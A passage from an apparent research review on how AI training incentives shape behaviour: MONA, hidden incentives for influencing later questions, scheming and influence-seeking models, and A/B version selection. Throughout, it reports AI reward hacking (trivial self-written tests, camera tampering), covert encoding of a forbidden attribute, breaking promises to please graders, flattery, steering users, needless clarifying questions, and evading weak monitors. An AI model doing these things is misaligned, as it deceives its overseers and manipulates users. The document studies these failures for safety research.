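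The disagreement is smaller than it first appears for present-day shopping assistants, because Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They have in mind future systems with superhuman abilities. An overseer might not be able to understand how such a system achieved a good outcome, so seeing the outcome could make a harmful plan look successful. By contrast, a customer can easily check whether her television has 8K resolution.

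### When to judge and how far to spread credit

The dispute involves two separate design choices: when the evaluator judges an answer, and how many answers receive credit for that judgement. Designers can wait for an answer's consequences before scoring it without sharing the score with later answers, and vice versa.

| | Only one reply or conversation earns the score | Two replies share the score |
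|---|---|---|
| Rating before the consequences | Therapy setting | Booking setting |
| Rating after the consequences | RLHS | Advice setting, second rating |

The marketplace experiment changed only when the assistant was judged. It supports Liang and colleagues' claim that later evidence can remove the reward for false promises, at least when the evidence exposes them. Both versions of the assistant earned credit for only one conversation, so the experiment does not test whether an assistant would learn to steer a customer from one conversation to the next.

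MONA's experiment with outcome-based approval assigned credit to only one step but let another model's later decision affect the score. The result supports Farquhar and colleagues' claim that a short horizon does not protect against reward hacking when approval depends on outcomes. It does not show that such hacking occurs in RLHS, where the evaluator learns specific facts about a purchase.

Williams and colleagues' advice setting combined shared credit with a later rating. The user gave the second rating after acting on the advice and enjoying the harmful activity, so her experience made the manipulation look good. Waiting longer might have revealed the harm. In the booking setting, the user would have discovered the lie as soon as she needed her ticket. Political flattery might never be exposed by a later event, so later ratings would be unlikely to help.

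The two choices become harder to separate when designers wait for real consequences. A user who rates Monday's answer on Friday may have received twenty other answers in between. Even if the rating is applied only to Monday's answer, training can favor answers that steer her toward later questions whose answers make the first one look good. RLHS avoids this because its simulated customer acts without further help from the assistant, and the score is final before a real user asks anything else.

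## Learners that influence later questions although only the present one is scored

A system trained with a discount factor of zero may still behave as if later questions matter. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration with very small learners, one of which had a single adjustable number. Some of these learners gave up present reward and gained from it later, although their training rule counted only present reward.

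Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score. They call it revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. In a continuing conversation, the incentive to control the questioner is always present, because easier questions bring higher scores. Per-question scoring does not remove this incentive and depends on the learning method to keep it hidden.

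### A game against one's past self

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player always gets a higher reward by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the other player is the agent itself, one round earlier.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
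|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

In either row, cooperating instead of defecting lowers the agent's current reward by half a point. It also moves the agent to the lower row for the next round, where every reward is one point higher. The net gain from cooperating is therefore −½ + γ, which is positive only if the discount factor γ is above ½. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −½, but an agent that values only the present should still defect every time.

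Krueger and colleagues want the agent to defect, despite the negative name. Cooperating in this game corresponds to steering a questioner, since the agent accepts a lower score now to get an easier position next time.

The other small test is closer to question answering. A learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the next round easier.

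### Which learners passed

The plain agent in the game used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that follows them. With γ at zero, it learned to defect and so passed its test. The plain learner in the prediction test also passed.

The arithmetic shows why. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the average push toward cooperation is proportional to

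p(1 − p) × (reward for cooperating − reward for defecting)

and the difference in brackets is −½ in both rows of the table. Having cooperated in the previous round raises both rewards by the same amount, so it cancels out. The agent gets no credit for the earlier choice that put it in the better row.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a widely used way of tuning learners. They trained ten, a hundred or a thousand agents side by side. At intervals of a fixed number of rounds, they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. Every agent still learned with γ at zero, yet large populations with short intervals often cooperated. In the prediction test, they often made the worse prediction that simplified the next round.

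### How a hidden incentive comes out

Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer time than the learning inside it. The procedure ranked agents only by their reward in the last round of each interval, but an agent that had cooperated just before that round started it one point ahead. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer learner that maximised total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

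Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with intervals of one round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current and previous choices, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns ½ for a single round, so selection copies it. After that, its previous choice is also a defection, so it earns −½. This is less than the agents that kept cooperating earn, so selection starts to replace it.

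The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. A Q-learner keeps an average of the rewards it has received for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, though in this test it chose at random 10% of the time. If it encountered both rows of the table equally often, its averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and it would defect. But it tends to repeat its last action, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. The two averages can then stay close together. Whenever the average for defecting becomes higher, the learner defects for a while, repeatedly earns −½ and goes back to cooperating.

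In 3 of 5 runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time with γ at zero. It failed in this way in 10 of 30 runs, including those five. The failures required an artificial start, in which the agent began in the better row with one planted memory of a bad defection. From other starts, it always learned to defect. The failure is therefore possible but not typical, though it persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds.

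These mechanisms suggest which ways of training a chat assistant are more likely to teach it to influence later questions, although Krueger and colleagues did not test language models. GRPO should be fairly safe if the attempts it compares are all replies to the same message, because an easier question raises every score in the group and so cancels out, as it did for the plain agent. A method that averaged ratings for each style of reply across many conversations, without allowing for the difficulty of the questions, could repeat the Q-learner's mistake, because a style that steers people toward easy questions would get the good ratings that easy questions bring.

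Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, generalises from such cases to distinguish the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is the natural unit that designers choose to reward, such as one game of chess or one question. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training actually penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Designers have to find out how long this is by examining the training process and running experiments. The two episodes differ in language models, whose basic training scores the prediction of one word fragment at a time but also encourages processing that helps with later fragments.

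### A news site whose readers drift

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click, and the site shows the network's top choice first. Readers of that type then become more interested in the topic, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the top article appeals to them. The network can become more accurate by learning what readers like, but also if their interests narrow or if hard-to-predict readers leave.

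Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of readers faster, and their interests both faster and further. Better recommendations alone would cause some drift, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than plain training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which they take to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds for larger systems, a test on a weak model could miss a problem that appears in its successor.

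The simulation is crude, and drift is built into it. The result also depends on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests do. The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase drift, but it doesn't estimate how much drift to expect on a real site.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. They run several copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each round, so if a learner makes the next round easier, a competitor gets the benefit. In the two small tests, swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, although groups of ten with one-round intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped every Q-learner from settling on cooperation.

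On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift caused by population-based training, and it made plain networks learn worse. This is probably because each copy of the site developed its own readership, so a network arriving from another copy had learned to recommend articles to different people.

### Choosing between versions of an assistant

A company that tests several versions of an assistant on its users and releases the most successful one is also running an outer loop. The comparison with population-based training is an inference, but the practice is well documented. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups using different versions. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

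Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe this selection for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH, which became the April update, was too eager to keep conversations going.

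Return visits remained a target after OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the goals in an October 2025 memo to staff included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

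A person may come back because the assistant solved her problem, or because it left her less able to manage without it. Choosing versions by how often users return rewards both, even if training scored every answer separately. A metric based on single replies can also favor a version that changes what users ask later, if each user keeps the same version throughout the test. Suppose 70% of ratings for version A are positive throughout. Version B starts at 69% and rises steadily to 73% over two weeks, because its users have moved to questions it handles well. Version B wins the test with an average of 71%, although training never credited an answer for the ratings of later ones. Population-based training produced cooperation in much the same way, by ranking agents on single rewards that their own earlier choices had raised.

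It is uncertain how strong this pressure is in practice. Picking the best of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, and it can favour only behaviour that some candidate already has. Carlsmith thinks informal outer loops, such as researchers keeping the training methods that work best, are weak enough to ignore when estimating the chance that a model will scheme. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* collects arguments about how systems come to act beyond the present episode. It leaves open whether engineers' tuning is strong enough to cause this, and calls for experiments. The GPT-4o case does not settle the question. Training on users' ratings had probably already made HH flattering, so selection favoured an existing fault, and the case does not show that HH changed what people asked next.

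The loop is much faster at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

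This is close to Krueger and colleagues' plain agent, because each accepted suggestion changes the code in which the next one appears. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, the kind that passed the small tests. But Cursor's full reward is more complicated and includes the chance to show further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its larger coding model, every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Each version must first pass a set of fixed tests. Users cannot alter these tests, so a version cannot gain an advantage at this step by influencing users. The company also runs A/B tests, in which one improved version produced 2.28% more edits that stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A follow-up is the user's next message, so dissatisfied follow-ups can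 become rarer either because the work was better or because the reply discouraged the user from objecting.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward by asking clarifying questions. The reward did not penalize it for code it had not written, so it asked a question when an edit looked risky. The share of replies with edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. This flaw gave too much credit for asking, while scoring replies one at a time in the CollabLLM experiments gave too little. The direction of the error therefore depends on the details of the score.

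Companies could adapt context swapping to A/B tests by assigning each user to a different version every day. Habits formed under one version would then affect the ratings of all versions. But the test would also stop crediting a version for teaching well or laying groundwork, so choosing between versions this way would bring back the capability loss from per-question scoring. Users halfway through long projects are also not interchangeable, and context swapping failed under that condition on the simulated news site.

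### Goals that extend past the question

Training and selection can also produce a system whose goals extend further into the future than anything they reward. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn the goal of collecting coins in that period or the goal of collecting them over all time, and either goal could earn the same reward. He argues that goals have no time limit by default, so adding one may take extra work. An oracle with a goal that has no time limit could have a reason to steer its questioner even if steering had never been rewarded.

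The main argument against this is that training penalises such goals whenever they reduce present reward. If a model has five minutes for a mathematics problem and uses them to write a letter urging the world to solve it some day, it gets a low score. Under per-question scoring, an oracle that gave a worse answer to influence the next question would also lose points.

However, if the training questions are unrelated, the model never has a chance to give a worse answer now to gain a better position later, so the open-ended goal never incurs that penalty. Training on isolated questions therefore gives the model no practice in steering, but it also removes the pressure against goals that would favour steering once real conversations begin.

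A model that understands its training might also avoid the penalty deliberately. *Non-myopia stories* describes a system that earns reward for collecting stamps but has come to value only blue ones. If its goal covers only the present day, it ignores other stamps and scores poorly. If its goal also covered the future, it could collect every colour for now to keep training from changing it, and it would score higher. Training could then favour the longer-term goal because it raises the present score. This requires a model that can predict how training will change it and plan accordingly, which is far beyond the small learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

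The post also describes how an agent could infer, by reasoning, a correlation like the one that misled the Q-learner. Today's stamp collector might conclude that yesterday's collector was similar enough to have made the same choice. Helping tomorrow's collector would then be evidence that yesterday's collector had helped today's. An agent that acts on this reasoning collects fewer stamps today, so training would normally select against it.

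Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models whose goal is success in training itself. Their behavior depends on how they define success. Under per-question scoring, a model that sought reward only on the current episode (all the actions that share a reward with the present one) would have no reason to steer the next question. Developers could probably detect such a model, for example by honestly offering it control of its own reward in a sealed environment. An influence-seeker would instead aim to be the model that developers keep and deploy, and would give up reward if that helped. Redwood Research warns that rejecting every model that visibly seeks reward could leave developers with influence-seekers that are harder to detect. If developers also chose model versions by how often questioners returned, an influence-seeker would have a motive to make them come back.

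Some evidence now suggests that training can make models more responsive to what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

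| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward completion (%) | Broke it when graders reward honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tasks, the saved versions also sided increasingly with graders on style, while their responses to other authorities changed much less. The released o3 had further training, so these figures do not describe it. They also do not measure how far ahead the models looked, because Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that pursue approval for its own sake and those that pursue it to protect some later goal.

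When each answer is scored separately, a model's beliefs about how many answers count may matter as much as its beliefs about what a good answer is. A reward-seeking model that wrongly believed its grader added up scores across the whole conversation might steer the questioner, even if it had been trained with a discount factor of zero. Højmark and colleagues did not vary this belief, but their method could be used to do so. One copy of a model would learn from documents in which graders score each answer alone, and the other from documents in which they score the total. If the second copy gave worse answers now to get easier questions later, the difference between the copies would measure how much of the steering came from the belief.

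## Scoring each step by an overseer's forecast

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) lies between per-question and cumulative scoring. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer it to ratings made in hindsight. The overseer's forecast counts toward the score of the current step, so an agent can earn credit for groundwork as soon as the overseer expects it to help.

### The two objectives

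Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

r₀ + a₀

where r₀ is the reward for the step itself and a₀ is overseer approval, a forecast made without seeing what the step leads to. No later reward appears in the sum.

The clarifying question in the earlier example lowered the current score by 0.3 of a point and raised the next answer's score by 0.6. If the overseer expects the full 0.6, the question earns 0.3 overall, as it would under a plain sum. If the overseer expects only 0.2, it earns −0.1 and training discourages it. Steering toward easier questions lowered the current score by 0.15 and raised later scores by 2 points. An overseer who sees no use in steering gives it no approval, so it earns −0.15. But an overseer who simply forecasts later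 scores, without asking where they come from, would give it 2 points of approval, and MONA would reward steering as strongly as the plain sum does. MONA can therefore separate help from steering only as well as the overseer can.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's authors, how the method differs from process supervision, the practice of scoring individual steps. Lindner answered that people now usually use the term to mean step scores that training still adds together. When the scores are added, an early step can earn credit by making later steps easier to score well on, no matter how carefully someone scores each step.

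### What the theorem on control covers

An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it. Farquhar and colleagues derive these incentives from a diagram in which arrows run from each action to whatever it affects. The agent has the incentive when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all those situations and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the reward for that result and the overseer's approval.

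If each reply is one step, the questioner's next message comes after the step being scored. MONA therefore removes the AI's incentive to control what she asks next, as per-question scoring does, but a reply can still earn credit for helping her with her next question.

False hopes can still influence the overseer's approval, so if the questioner is also the overseer, the agent has an incentive to control what she believes. Someone else should give the approval, preferably someone who does not rely on the agent's account of its own work.

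The theorem is also limited to an agent's incentives and does not guarantee its behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent may take the first step of a reward hack by accident, because that step scores well now, and then exploit the hack. It may also pursue a hack because of a character it acquired in other training.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the main language-model experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in words, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the code. A judge model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether each was valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score was the share of the tests Gemini had written that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues measured the code's real quality with separate tests not used in training.

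Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with their own score and the code's later score. MONA credited them only with their own score. That score served as approval because tests are useful only as preparation for good code.

Ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that were correct but trivial. In a typical case Lindner described to Filan, the test gives a counting function an empty list and expects zero, and the code returns zero for every input. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved more measured reward than MONA but produced worse code.

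The judge was unlikely to prevent this under ordinary training, because the scores for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the code. If easier tests raised the pass rate from 70% to 100%, the credit for the tests would rise by 0.3 before any discount, three times as much as a perfect mark for correctness would add. Under MONA, the 0.3 is credited only to the code.

It is less obvious why MONA produced good tests, since a trivial test can also be correct. When Filan pressed him, Lindner said the judge probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, although its instructions covered only correctness. He also thought the model was unlikely to write trivial tests to begin with. The team never tried a judge that scored correctness alone. If good and bad tests had received the same score, MONA would have given the agent no incentive to write good ones. *Agentic In-Context Learning*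 (2026) similarly proves that, for step rewards in general, the best final outcome is no longer guaranteed if the best action ties with a worse one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how much a model can learn under MONA. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without that prompt, ordinary training still led to trivial tests, while the model learned nothing new under MONA. Some of the improvement in its code under MONA may therefore come from skill that the prompt had suppressed.

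MONA also did nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. The agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected output for each test, though the length penalty discouraged this.

Ordinary training does not always lead to a multi-step reward hack, either. In an auction experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected two agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents' rewards rose while they tried this, but they then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The team suspects problems with the training setup, so the result is inconclusive.

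### Approval from a frozen model

In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. One personal attribute predicted the right answer better than anything else, but the agent was supposed to ignore it. Ordinary training taught the agent to covertly encode the attribute in its summaries, which raised its score above what an honest summary would have allowed. With MONA, the agent lost that extra score but came close to the best result possible without the attribute.

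Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model, which training did not change, read each summary and made the decision, and the result became the summary's approval. The agent learned to convey the attribute through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

CollabLLM is similar in that it scores each reply using simulated continuations of the conversation. The theorem's protection does not apply to such a score, because a reply could score higher by leading the simulated user toward an easier request.

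### From forecasts to replayed outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table shows each one applied to a clarifying question and to a tutor's decision to withhold a solution.

| Source of approval | Clarifying question | Withheld solution |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Would the user's answer help the overseer write the reply? | Could the overseer teach the rest from here? |
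| Overseer predicts the value of the step if the agent continues | Is the agent likely to reply better once it has the answer? | Is the student likely to learn more from the agent's next hints? |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Traders estimate how satisfied the user will be | Traders estimate the student's exam grade |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Overseer answers a simulated user, and a judge scores the result | Overseer teaches a simulated student, who then takes a test |
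| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | The AI answers a simulated user, as in CollabLLM | The AI teaches a simulated student, who then takes a test |
| Real outcome | The user's rating at the end of the conversation | The student's real exam grade |

If the approval score is the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that scoring each step by the overseer's prediction of its value will be the right choice in many cases, and they did this in their main experiments. This is less restrictive than scoring a step by how the overseer would finish the task, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced or carried out.

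Most clarifying questions do not need outcome-based approval. An overseer can see from the request that it has two meanings, and M R and colleagues already define a question's value as a forecast. Withholding a solution from a student is harder to judge because its value depends on what the student does next. Scarlatos and colleagues handled this with a model that predicted whether the student's next message would be correct.

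The tutoring experiments also suggest that training on approval alone can sacrifice some performance. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained only on judges' approval raised the student's solve rate less than versions also rewarded for the student's success. But those judges did not forecast how much the student would learn, and an overseer who did might recover some of the difference.

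Better forecasting can also make approval less safe. Filan said the danger arises when an overseer foresees that a step will raise later scores but not that they will rise for a bad reason. An overseer who foresees neither, or both, gives the step no special approval. Lindner thought this partial foresight unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

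Suppose traders forecast how satisfied the doctor from the earlier example will be with her month of research. They might realise that a discouraging note about doses would make her drop a difficult comparison and be happier with the finished work. The market price would rise, and the overseer would approve the note without learning why the price rose.

### How much work to score at once

A step can be one reply, one web request or a day of work. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Within those limits, larger steps let the agent find better strategies. Lindner suggested that a research agent might work for an hour instead of a day before the overseer judges whether its approach is good.

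This would help when the doctor assesses the drug. With hourly steps, an overseer could approve the agent's decision to record doses that the doctor had not yet asked about. If a progress report persuaded her to drop the comparison, the easier work that followed would not raise the report's score unless the overseer approved of the persuasion.

Scoring each step still requires good forecasts. Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded an agent only for reaching milestones in household tasks, and it often reached them in ways that led to failure later. Overseer approval is meant to penalise such steps before the failure occurs, but their experiment did not include it.

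The safe step size also shrinks as agents become more capable. An hour of work by a weak agent may contain nothing that an overseer would miss, but Farquhar and colleagues expect strongly superhuman systems to need much shorter steps, though they do not know how short.

### Good moves that nobody would approve

MONA's main drawback is that an agent does not learn strategies whose value the overseer cannot see, even if they are excellent. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought the same would not have approved it.

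Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the example was so clear. Lee took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators seemed to understand it fairly quickly, so a panel of experts might have approved it after some thought. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder cases, because people had to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would measure the loss in capability, at least for a game with a perfectly defined goal.

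Farquhar and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect some improvement over the overseer. They prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after taking over from the agent, an agent that maximises MONA's objective will earn at least as much as the expert from any starting point. For example, suppose the expert would normally choose a move worth 5, but another move would be worth 7 with the expert playing on. The agent chooses the second move, while an agent that only imitated the expert would choose the first. The proof assumes that the forecasts are exact, which a human overseer's are not, and it covers measured reward, which may differ from what the designers want.

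Lindner expects people to judge ideas much better than they produce them. He told Filan that he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would not have thought of himself. An agent can also explain an unusual step before the overseer scores it. That would help the doctor's agent justify checking an obscure safety problem first. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a persuasive one can earn approval for a bad step.

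In 2025, they advised developers against using MONA on current systems, because people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. They recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for failures that a developer could not tolerate even rarely and did not trust a monitor to catch. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

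Following the advice would change the training of chatbots less than that of agents. Lindner described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of replies, as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The loss would be larger in tasks with many steps, where somebody would have to produce a forecast for each step, which Lindner expects to be expensive.

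### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training, which rewards only the next step, makes learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer can wait to score an agent's email until a reply shows how well it worked. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. To teach a clever strategy, the overseer must already understand why each step will work, so it may need to be more intelligent than the agent.

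Ngo also argued that a short horizon does not rule out any particular behaviour. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s. An agent with a long horizon would learn the same behaviour from the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation)

because such an agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the best value that can follow, which cancels the subtraction. Suppose a clarifying question has an approval of 0.9, the best reply after it has an approval of 1, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the question is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and its full value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as its approval. If an overseer's approval favours a dangerous plan, training will favour it with either horizon.

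The equivalence holds only if the agent cannot interfere with its training, as Ngo acknowledged. An agent with a long horizon has much more reason than a myopic one to seek out situations in which it can inflate its scores. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to learn to do this by tampering with the training code. He found it more plausible that they would learn to manipulate people, but argued that a myopic agent capable enough to be useful would have the same problem.

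Ngo's example, which Filan put to Lindner, is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which contains persuasive pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined propaganda persuades her, or if she notices only that the book will sell, she approves the paragraph. Ngo argued that if she can't imagine the book in enough detail to be persuaded, she also can't approve other plans that depend on similar detail, such as making particular bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it.

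Lindner accepted that a manipulative plan like this could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it because each early step would have to look good to the overseer before the plan had worked. Filan replied with a hypothetical chemistry agent whose product happens to make people slightly intoxicated and easily pleased. The overseer foresees being pleased and approves, so training gradually pushes the agent toward stronger versions of the product. Lindner had no general solution. He said that in such cases the outcome was leaking into the approval, and that preventing this was the key problem in designing approval.

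Supporters of myopic training had given Ngo a different answer in 2020. They argued that someone has to forecast long-term effects anyway, because training cannot wait decades for results, and that it is safer for a person to make the forecast than for the agent to make it. They also expected small errors in approval to be less dangerous than small errors in a reward for outcomes, because a person would usually disapprove of a drastic step when she saw it.

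Ngo's objection is strongest for long plans that depend on many details. An overseer can approve a clarifying question without imagining the later conversation in enough detail to be influenced by it. She only has to see that the request is ambiguous and that the answer will clarify it. But when she judges a step in a month-long research project, a vague forecast would miss much of the useful groundwork, and a detailed one could let the agent influence her approval.

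### Training the overseer as well

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. Heath used a small grid puzzle from the MONA paper, in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with exact approval. Heath replaced exact approval with two simple models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the score.

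With the best trained overseer, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, while the original experiments had about a million. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the trained overseer was safe.

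Heath did not repeat the language-model experiments. Lindner had told Filan that he most wanted to see MONA tested on realistic agents, and that he expected such tests to be much easier than when his team began. He had been surprised that random errors in approval hurt the agent so little in the grid puzzle, but thought systematic errors could do more damage. A trained overseer is likely to make systematic errors, because it repeats the mistakes it learned from its examples.

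## Looking a few answers ahead: short horizons and discount factors

Overseer approval replaces later scores with a forecast. Designers without a good forecaster can instead use the actual later scores but limit their influence. A discount factor gives each successive score less weight. A cut-off counts the scores of the next M answers in full and ignores the rest. CollabLLM's window is a cut-off of this kind.

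### Which moves pay

Suppose a move costs c points now and returns b points after k answers. With a discount factor γ, training encourages the move if

γᵏ × b > c

or, put another way, if γ is above (c/b)^(1/k). With a cut-off, training encourages the move if b is larger than c and k is no larger than M.

In the earlier example, a clarifying question cost 0.3 and returned 0.6 on the next answer, so it pays when γ is above 0.5. Withholding a solution cost 0.3 and returned 1 point after ten questions, so γ¹⁰ has to exceed 0.3, which puts γ above about 0.89. Steering cost 0.15 and returned 0.1 on each of the next 20 answers, so its returns have to be added up:

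0.1 × (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰) > 0.15

Unless γ is close to 1, the sum in brackets is almost exactly γ / (1 − γ), and steering pays above about 0.6.

| Move | Pays with a discount factor above | Pays with a cut-off after |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 1 further answer |
| Steering toward easier questions | about 0.6 | 2 further answers |
| Withholding a solution | about 0.89 | 10 further answers |

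A discount factor between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore encourages clarifying questions without encouraging steering, and so does a cut-off after one further answer. The cut-off tolerates more scoring error. It gives the clarifying question a credit of +0.3 and steering −0.05, while a discount factor of 0.55 gives them +0.03 and −0.03. A slightly inaccurate scorer could reverse the signs of those smaller credits.

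Every horizon or discount factor that encourages withholding a solution also encourages steering. At a discount factor of 0.89, withholding earns about 0.01 and steering earns about 0.58.

Steering may also lower the current answer's score by less than this, since one discouraging adjective does an answer little harm. If the loss falls from 0.15 to 0.05, steering raises the discounted total at any discount factor above about one third, so every discount factor that rewards the clarifying question rewards steering too. A cut-off after one further answer no longer rules out steering either, because steering gains 0.1 on the next answer. But if the original nudge affected only one later answer, it would lose 0.15 to gain 0.1, and no discount factor would reward it. Whether a safe setting exists depends on how long each benefit takes to arrive, how long it lasts and how much the move lowers the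 current score. Designers can estimate these for clarifying questions, but not for kinds of steering that nobody has thought of.

### From failure to tampering in a grid puzzle

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox, the grid puzzle that Heath later used. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera in the bottom right. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole.

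The agent also received approval, which Farquhar and colleagues calculated from the future reward of a policy that solves the puzzle as intended. They added random noise to this approval to imitate an overseer who forecasts badly. With exact forecasts, an agent that counted only the present step solved the puzzle as intended, and agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy forecasts, agents with very short horizons often failed to get a box into the hole. Agents with longer horizons solved the puzzle as intended, and those with still longer horizons tampered with the camera. The noisier the forecasts were, the longer the horizon an agent needed to succeed.

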